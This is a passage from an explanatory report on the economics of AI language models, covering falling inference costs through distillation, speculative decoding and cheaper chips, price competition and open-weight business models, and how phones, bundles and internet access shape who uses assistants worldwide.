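The extra training can quickly save more computing than it uses. In Epoch AI's data, Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 33 billion weights and took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, six times as many, because Alibaba trained it on 554 tokens per weight. But Qwen needs about 75 billion fewer operations for each token it reads or writes, so the savings equal the extra training after about 39 trillion tokens. Google said in 2026 that its products were handling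 1.2 billion tokens a second, a rate that would reach 39 trillion in nine hours. Few models have nearly as much traffic, but this calculation also ignores that Qwen is a much better model than Chinchilla.

Epoch AI's figure of 3.1-fold yearly growth somewhat overstates the change because it counts only active weights. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active weight but only 22 per total weight, almost exactly what DeepMind recommended. Some of the growth therefore comes from the spread of mixture-of-experts models, though dense models like Qwen2.5-32B show that developers also began training models for longer.

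Training text has also improved. DeepSeek reports that before their final rounds of training, V4.1-Flash had about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as V4-Pro, even though Flash has a third of the total weights and a quarter of the active ones. DeepSeek trained Flash on 45 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, and gives better data as one reason for the result.

### Learning from another model

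Distillation helps a small model get more out of its training. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a larger model, the teacher, can provide a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, it might give 97% to Canberra and 2% to Sydney. Training adjusts the small model, the student, until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The student learns which wrong answers are plausible as well as which answer is correct. If the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from its written answers instead, which has led to disputes over the use of closed models as teachers.

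DeepSeek used a version of this method for V4. It first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single student to match all of them. The student wrote its own text, and at each position the software computed this penalty:

*penalty = sum over all tokens of: student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)*

Training penalizes the student model heavily when it assigns a high probability to a token that a teacher model rates as unlikely. The student trains on text it generated itself, so the teachers' feedback corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

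Distillation reduces the arithmetic per token only if the student uses fewer weights per token than the model it replaces. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the teacher had 30.5 billion weights and used 3.3 billion per token, while the student was a dense model with 3.3 billion. The student needed the same amount of arithmetic per token but only about a ninth of the memory.

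### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

Decoding is slow because the chips fetch the weights again for each token. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from each fetch. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the main model can do this without changing the quality of the text. If the main model gives a drafted token at least as high a probability as the small model did, it accepts the token. If it gives the token a lower probability, it accepts it only some of the time. For example, if the small model gave a token a probability of 80% and the main model gives it 60%, the main model accepts it 60/80, or 75%, of the time. At the first rejection, the main model replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft. This rule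 makes every possible text exactly as likely as if the main model had written it alone.

The average time per token is the total time for drafting and checking divided by the number of tokens gained. If drafting takes 1 millisecond, checking takes 10 and each round yields four tokens, a token takes 2.75 milliseconds on average instead of 10.

A drafter that guesses all positions at once can produce nonsense, such as "of problem" where either "of course" or "no problem" would fit. DSpark, developed by DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a small component that accounts for the previous drafted token. It also estimates how likely each token is to pass checking and drops the doubtful ones when the servers are busy, because checking them uses computation that other users' requests may need. In DeepSeek's live service, V4-Flash generated text 60–85% faster for each user than with the company's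 previous drafter, at the same total output.

Speculative decoding uses processors that would otherwise be waiting for memory, though it adds some arithmetic for rejected tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decoding speed at a given batch size but raises a host's total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

### Faster chips and shorter numbers

AI chips have become more expensive, but each calculation they do costs much less. Nvidia's best AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the newer one did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

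Epoch AI also calculated the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%, which is close to the 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware in the MIT estimate. Performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use the speeds on the chips' specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

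Lower precision brings a further gain, which the 49% figure leaves out because it adjusts for the number of bits in each operation. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed at which chips can multiply numbers. Developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch and less space to store, so reducing the precision of a finished model (quantization) helps it fit on a home computer. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its experts' weights in 4 bits, which saves memory, although current chips multiply them no faster than 8-bit weights.

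Chips have improved at running agents by more than their arithmetic speed alone indicates. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

### GPT-3 compared with models from 2026

The table compares GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, with recent mixture-of-experts models by counting two operations per active weight. It leaves out the operations used for attention.

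| Model | Total weights | Active weights per written token | Operations per written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about an eleventh of GPT-3's arithmetic to write a token. The saving is larger for reading, because its design lets most of the prompt skip the upper half of the layers. It uses 8 billion weights per token there, so reading takes 16 billion operations, about 22 times fewer than GPT-3. For a 300-word question and a 600-word answer, or about 400 and 800 tokens, GPT-3 needs 420 trillion operations and V4.1-Flash needs 32 trillion, a 13-fold difference. (The total in the table leaves out another 196 billion numbers in lookup tables, which take up memory but need very little arithmetic.)

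V4.1-Flash is also far more capable than GPT-3. DeepSeek reports that it performs about as well as closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks, except on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. A model that only had to match GPT-3 could be much smaller, so the saving in computing at equal quality is more than 13-fold.

GPT-3 needs only 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI used most of the efficiency gains to make Kimi K3 stronger rather than cheaper.

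### Longer answers and longer inputs

Much of this saving disappears when models write more, as reasoning models do. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Letting it reason at length before answering multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, bringing the total to 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older model.

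Agents make inputs longer. A coding agent may have to process a large part of a project's files, along with everything it has done so far, to write a few lines. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million a second, 40 times fewer. This is why DeepSeek put so much work into reducing the computing needed to process prompts and the size of caches.

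Heavy users already need a great deal of computing. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI estimates that models generated about a million of those tokens per employee per day, the equivalent of 1,250 answers of 600 words each.

Token use has been growing about 10-fold a year by two rough measures, Google's traffic and an estimate for all providers. The capacity of the world's chips to run a model of fixed size has been growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI concludes that a computing shortage is likely if both trends continue, though it doesn't know how large the models behind the traffic are, and smaller models need less capacity. In a shortage, it expects the strongest models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

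## Why companies sell cheaply, offer free use and give weights away

When computing gets cheaper, a company spends less to produce each answer. Customers benefit only if the company also lowers its price, which usually takes competition.

### How a price relates to the cost of computing

A company that sells tokens pays for its chips by the hour, whether or not customers use them. Suppose it rents a rack for $200 an hour, and the rack can generate 200 million tokens in that time. The computing costs $1 per million tokens if customers use all of this capacity, and $2 if they use half. If the company charges $3 per million tokens and customers use half the capacity, its gross margin is $1, or a third of the price, and that has to cover its staff and any free use.

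A developer also has to recover the cost of training. If it spent $100 million on a model and sells 100 trillion tokens before customers move on, each million tokens has to bring in another $1. But the training money has already been spent when sales begin. A developer that would like to charge $3.50 per million tokens still gains by selling at $2.50 if it would otherwise lose the customer, because $2.50 is 50 cents more than the cost of computing. Competition can therefore push prices too low to recover the cost of training, even when every sale brings in more than the computing costs.

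The developer of a closed model has some protection against this, since competitors can offer only a different model. Fortune (2026) compared list prices in July:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.87 |

Part of the gap reflects quality, as Kimi K3 scored below Fable 5 in Moonshot AI's own tests.

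Closed developers compete on price too. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which makes software that tracks business spending. The average price that American firms on its platform paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, partly because developers cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. OpenAI's customers paid 48 cents on average and Anthropic's paid 90 cents. Ramp's chief economist thinks Anthropic can probably still charge more because customers prefer its models, but that this advantage is shrinking. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

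### When any host can sell the same model

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's protection from competitors, because any company with enough chips can then sell the same model. *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Cheryl Wu of GovAI, a research organisation, examines this effect and is summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Its clearest case is Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights and began selling the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to hundreds of models.

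Other hosts were selling the model within hours, according to the Chinese journalist 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. There were 12 of them after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%.

Ho and Wu found that developers generally lose much of their share when they charge more than the cheapest host. They estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, and the rest goes to hosting companies that did not pay for the training. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these hosts, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

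Competition reduces some companies' margins more than others'. Z.ai kept 18.9% of its API revenue after direct costs in 2025 and 24.6% in the first half of 2026. For DeepSeek's V4 models, Ho and Wu estimate 70% to 80%, even though DeepSeek's prices are among the lowest. They credit its efficient inference and its decision to use most of its chips for training. A company with lower costs than competing hosts keeps the difference. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so its competitors may narrow the cost gap.

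### What a developer gains by publishing weights

A developer that gives away its main product needs another way to benefit from it. One benefit is reach, since other companies can build products on a model they can download and modify. Fortune (2026) describes two cases from August. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it had previously done with Anthropic's Claude, and the legal software company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3.

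In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers are programmers who can switch models easily, so they probably respond to a low price sooner than the average American company does.

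Wide use alone does not pay for training, but a developer can still sell subscriptions and access to its own API, or install its model on customers' servers. These installations for banks, government agencies and state-owned companies brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a margin of 48.8%. But each one needed its own delivery and maintenance work, so the business was hard to expand. Z.ai moved towards cloud services, and the installations' share of revenue fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

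The income is still small by American standards. Stewart gives yearly revenue, projected from recent sales, of $1.8 billion for Z.ai and $1 billion each for Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Together with ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Investors appear to expect growth. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts Moonshot's valuation at about 50 times its yearly revenue, against 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. A popular free model can help a company raise money long before it makes a profit.

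A company that rents out servers has a more direct motive. Alibaba publishes Qwen and also runs a large cloud business, so it can earn money when customers run Qwen, or any other open-weight model, on its servers. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was growing by 45% a year. Alibaba's chief executive says open models have raised demand for cloud services, though the revenue figure does not separate their effect from that of AI's general growth. Amazon is in a similar position with Ergo.

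Open weights also limit what competitors can charge. If a free model does most jobs well enough, companies can charge high prices for closed models only for the remaining jobs. Investors fear that models will become interchangeable goods with thin margins, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that the model now costs less than some Chinese open-weight models. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic probably also contributed to such cuts. Open-weight releases put pressure on other open-weight developers too. Fortune reported that Z.ai's shares fell by 40% after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

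The Chinese government also encourages the practice. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support has played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not the only cause. They warn that this support may not continue and that nobody yet knows whether the developers' business plans will work in the long run.

### Kimi K3 and other companies' computers

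Moonshot AI could not serve everyone who wanted to use Kimi K3, which gave it a further reason to publish the model's 2.8 trillion weights. It launched the model on 17 July 2026 through its own apps and API. On 19 July it stopped selling new subscriptions (Caixin, *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups*, 2026). Requests in the first 48 hours had brought its chips close to their limit, so it reserved the available capacity for existing subscribers (TechNode, 2026). Moonshot promised to reopen sign-ups gradually. It also split its subscription into one plan for the web, app and office features and another for programming, to spread the load more evenly (The Decoder, *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*, 2026).

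Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American competitors. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), argues that publishing weights lets a developer draw on computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. He does not think the chip shortage fully explains why Chinese companies publish weights, but it makes doing so more attractive.

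Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July. Seven hosts were soon selling the model on OpenRouter. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the same day that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Hosts of GLM 5.3 Flash did compete on price, but that competition had nearly three weeks to develop. Few companies can run a model as large as Kimi K3, which also weakens the pressure on its price.

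K3's licence may also have kept prices up. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it asked very large users only to display the model's name. With K3, companies that sell access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. If a host charged $15 per million written tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 without using any of its own chips, and the host would have less room to cut its price.

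Moonshot may find the licence hard to enforce. American copyright law normally requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights, so a court might decide that nobody owns copyright in them. Moonshot would also have to find out which hosts use its model and how much they earn. Companies that run K3 only for their own work owe Moonshot nothing under the licence. Still, large cloud companies may prefer a contract to a legal dispute. Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Bedrock in October 2026 and agreed to share the revenue, 张 reports.

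### Who pays for free use

Most people who use a model do not pay for it. About 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, and computing for the rest cost OpenAI $3.9 billion a year, according to figures from The Information that Ho and Wu cite. That is about $4.60 a year for each free user, or about $87 for the 19 free users to every paying one. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so one subscription could cover all 19 and leave about $153 for the subscriber's own use and the company's other expenses.

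OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and gets about half of its revenue from businesses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Free users can become paying customers later or show their employers what the product does.

Advertisers pay a growing share of the cost of free use. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a "last resort". By August, its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about a quarter of what free users cost OpenAI in 2025.

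The Chinese company MiniMax earned little from its consumer apps, even with advertising. The apps, which include the AI companion Talkie, had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of them paid. Advertising on Talkie brought in a fifth of the company's total revenue. After direct costs, MiniMax kept 4.7% of the revenue from these apps, compared with 69.4% of the revenue from its services for businesses and programmers.

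A company with another profitable business can afford to give more away. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the chat app Doubao, which has about 380 million monthly users in China. Its video model, Seedance, has made short dramas much cheaper to produce. The producers buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, to attract viewers. Ho and Wu cite an industry source who says that makers of AI dramas were spending about 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms at the peak.

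Investors cover the costs that revenue from subscribers, businesses and advertisers does not. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026, using figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The dollar value of Anthropic's adjusted result is calculated from its margin.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
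| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | About $2.5 billion profit |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind. Both companies' adjusted results leave out the shares they give employees as pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that these came to another $2.6 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. With everything included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

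OpenAI had costs of about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the previous quarter. Free use accounts for little of that spending. At the 2025 rate, free users cost about $1 billion a quarter, and even twice that would be less than a tenth of the company's $20.9 billion in quarterly costs. OpenAI is raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The first part of the fundraising brought in $11 billion, about as much as the company's adjusted loss for one quarter.

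### Whether prices would rise without new investment

An overall loss does not show whether a company loses money on each answer. A simple sum separates the parts:

*operating result = tokens sold × (price − computing cost per token) − free use − training and research − other costs*

If a company charges less than the computing cost, every sale adds to its loss, and without investors it has to charge more or stop selling. A company that charges more than the computing cost but still loses money can reduce the loss without raising prices, for example by training fewer models.

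People who expect higher prices can point to OpenAI, which would have had to charge 2.1 times as much to break even in the third quarter with the same sales and costs. Landymore warns that investors will start asking hard questions unless such companies become profitable. Some of the spending is also difficult to cut. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which it would still owe if its growth stopped. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

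But a company in that position could not double its prices without losing many customers to a competitor or to an open-weight model. Long-term commitments could even push prices down, because a company that has to pay for chips anyway would rather sell their capacity cheaply than leave them idle.

The available margins also suggest that many sellers do not need investors to cover the cost of each answer. Z.ai's API earns more than its direct costs, and DeepSeek's earns several times its direct costs if Ho and Wu's estimate is right. Anthropic's revenue covered its operating costs, including training but excluding employees' shares and the donation charges. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. In November it offered new shares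 that would bring in another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, based on the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic could therefore keep operating for some time if investors lost interest. OpenAI's published results do not show how much it earns or loses on an average paid answer.

Prices could still rise if investors stopped paying for data centres. Some companies that rent chips to AI developers borrowed to build before they had tenants. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds behind such projects could be in trouble if token prices fall too far, Roytburg reports. If lenders withdrew while demand kept growing, computing would become scarce and hosts would pay more for it. Anthropic already pays significantly more for computing under short-term contracts than under its multi-year deals, and blames this for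 most of its third-quarter operating loss. But chips already installed would keep working even if their owner went bankrupt, and a buyer who got them cheaply could rent them out for less.

A large, lasting price rise is unlikely for models with public weights unless computing itself becomes more expensive. If Moonshot ran out of money, other hosts could keep selling access to Kimi K3 without having to recover the cost of training it. A lack of money would do more harm to the development of new models. Developers would release fewer of them, and the price of a given level of ability would fall more slowly.

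Free use is more vulnerable to cutbacks than paid use, because a company can reduce it without losing subscription revenue. A developer short of money could show free users more advertisements, lower their daily limits or give them a smaller model before raising prices for paying customers.

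## Phones, free apps and the people still without access

A free service spreads fastest when people need nothing new to use it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, billions of people already had a phone with a browser, paid for mobile data and typed messages every day.

### Why a cheap phone is enough

The model runs in a data centre, so the phone only has to send a question and display the answer. A 600-word answer is about 4 kilobytes of text, hundreds of times smaller than a typical phone photo. A slow 3G connection of one megabit per second carries it in about three hundredths of a second. The app sends some extra data around the text, but the user still spends most of the waiting time on the model's writing. An old phone therefore gets the same answer as a new one, at almost the same speed. (Small models that run on the phone itself do need a good chip and enough memory.)

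Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes electricity, connectivity and computing as the earlier technologies that AI depends on. People had spent decades paying for all three, so OpenAI could offer them ChatGPT through a web page. It added an iPhone app in May 2023 and an Android app that July. Apple's and Google's app stores handled installation, updates and payment. In April 2024 OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account.

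ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook six years, which fits if the count starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. The comparison is not quite fair, because Facebook grew while much of the world was still buying its first smartphone.

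### How many people use the main assistants

Companies choose whether to report weekly users, monthly users or registered accounts. A weekly figure covers people who used the service in the past seven days, a monthly figure also includes occasional users, and registered accounts include people who tried it once and never came back. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The table adds figures from Meta and for ByteDance's Doubao.

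| Assistant | Users | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 1.2 billion | Weekly users | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | More than 1 billion | Monthly users | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly users across Meta's apps | May 2025 |
| Doubao | About 380 million | Monthly users in China | 2026 |

Adding these numbers would count many people twice, since the same person can use ChatGPT at work and Meta AI in WhatsApp. The gap between the top two is also wider than it looks, because ChatGPT's figure is weekly and its monthly figure must be higher.

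Gemini is catching up with ChatGPT in the United States. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share of prompts sent to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish its panel size or a margin of error, but a shift this large is unlikely to be pure noise.

### How often people use them, and for what

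Many people who have tried an assistant use it only now and then. In a February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults said they use ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023 (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may account for part of the latest increase.

Frequent use is growing faster. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polls by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, which avoids the usual problem of online polls attracting people who already like technology. The next poll cannot confirm the trend directly because, from October, the highest answer people could choose was "5 or more days" (Epoch AI, *Polling on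 AI usage*, 2026).

The largest published study of what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. They used software to classify more than a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no researcher had to read users' messages. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Programming made up about 4% of messages. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

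The users had also become more like the general population. In ChatGPT's first months, about 80% of the users whose first names suggested a gender had typically male names, but by June 2025 slightly more than half had typically female names. Users were still young, and adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out the business accounts and coding tools used for much of the paid work.

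### Assistants that come with the phone

Many people now use a language model without looking for one. Google puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, above ordinary search results. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults read these summaries, compared with 49% who use chatbots.

That difference will become harder to measure. Google also offers AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions as in a chat. In July 2026, Google's chief executive called the two "one seamless search experience" in Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By November, both were merging with ordinary search into a single product, according to Haynes (2026), *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

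Phones come with assistants too. Google has been replacing its older voice assistant on Android with Gemini. Since December 2024, owners of recent iPhones have been able to let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's own models would build on Gemini. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. WhatsApp has more than three billion monthly users, which explains how Meta AI reached a billion monthly users so soon after its launch in 2023. Some of them may have asked only one question in a month after tapping a button in a chat window, so people probably use Meta AI much less than ChatGPT.

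In India, telecom companies and OpenAI have given away paid AI plans. In July 2025 Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a search assistant with a list price of 17,000 rupees (about $200) a year. That October, Reliance Jio began offering 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, worth about $400, to customers aged 18 to 25 with an unlimited 5G contract. It later extended the offer to older customers. In November OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan that normally costs 399 rupees a month, free for a year to anyone in India who signed up during the promotion.

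The telecom company can give customers a reason to choose a more expensive contract, and the AI company gets users who may pay once the offer ends. India had about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by early 2026, more than any country except the United States, according to CIOL. That is about 7% of India's population. The earliest Jio customers keep their free plan until the spring of 2027, so Google won't know until then how many of them are willing to pay.

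### What the owners of phones and messaging apps can refuse

An assistant that reaches people through another company's product depends on that company's permission. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026, but kept its own assistant on WhatsApp. Meta argued that it had built the service for businesses to talk to customers and that chatbots were straining its systems. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, and it had to move them to its own app and website. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during its investigation, and the European Commission opened its own case the same month.

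Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, sometimes because a government asks them to. DeepSeek's app disappeared from South Korea's stores in February 2025, after the privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. It returned in April. Google can also pay phone makers to install its own assistant, Gemini. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company was paying Samsung to do this. A federal judge in Washington later barred Google from making such deals exclusive, but let it keep paying.

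These companies have less power over someone determined to use ChatGPT, who can open its website in the phone's browser whatever Apple or Meta decides about the app. Defaults matter most to people who would never go to that trouble, who probably include most of the next billion users.

### Who is offline

About 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion do not, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Women are less likely to be online than men (74% against 79%), and rural people are much less likely to be online than city dwellers (63% against 82%).

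Lack of network coverage explains little of this. A 3G signal or better reaches 97% of the world's population, leaving about 250 million people out of range, so at least 1.7 billion of the people offline live where a phone could connect. Many of them have no phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, even a basic one that cannot run apps. Others cannot afford data or lack the skills to use it. Faster 5G networks cover only 4% of people in low-income countries. This makes little difference to someone reading text, but a bundle like Jio's would be useless there.

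Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, about twice as many as ITU counts as offline. Both figures can be true because someone who occasionally goes online on a borrowed phone counts as an internet user but may have no dependable power supply or device.

Still, most people who do not use an assistant are already online. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about a fifth of all internet users. Income, language and national borders would continue to affect who uses these models even if everyone were online.

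### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates use from anonymised data on its own products, which it adjusts for each country's mix of devices and its internet access. Its figures cover the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. The richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South" both grew:

| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
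| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |

The gap in use between the North and the South grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025. Microsoft (2026) described the divide as widening because use in the North had grown nearly twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, use grew by about 8% in both groups, and the North's rate stayed at 1.75 times the South's. The first quarter of 2026 is stronger evidence of a widening divide, because the gap reached 12.1 points and the ratio rose slightly, to 1.79.

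The share of working-age people who use AI varies widely within each group. Microsoft's first-quarter report (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, at 70.1%, and the United States 21st, at 31.3%. In some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia, the share is below 10%.

Microsoft's worldwide figure is probably too low. It puts use at 17.8% of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. That is about 940 million people, hardly more than the weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT alone in February. Some of ChatGPT's users are outside this age range or have two accounts, but many other people use only Gemini, Meta AI or a Chinese app. Microsoft also relies more on its adjustments in countries where people mostly use phones, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of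 China. The ranking of rich and poor countries is more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found a similar pattern among users of its model Claude. A country with 1% more output per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person, so a country twice as rich would have about 60% more. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, and India about a quarter as much. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its use probably follows income more closely than the use of a general chat app does.

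Price alone cannot explain such gaps, because they also exist within the United States, where nearly everyone can get a free assistant. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that, in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 76.7% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Richer households tend to have more members, which makes it more likely that at least one has used AI. Their members are also more likely to have office jobs and degrees that give them uses for a model.

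### Languages

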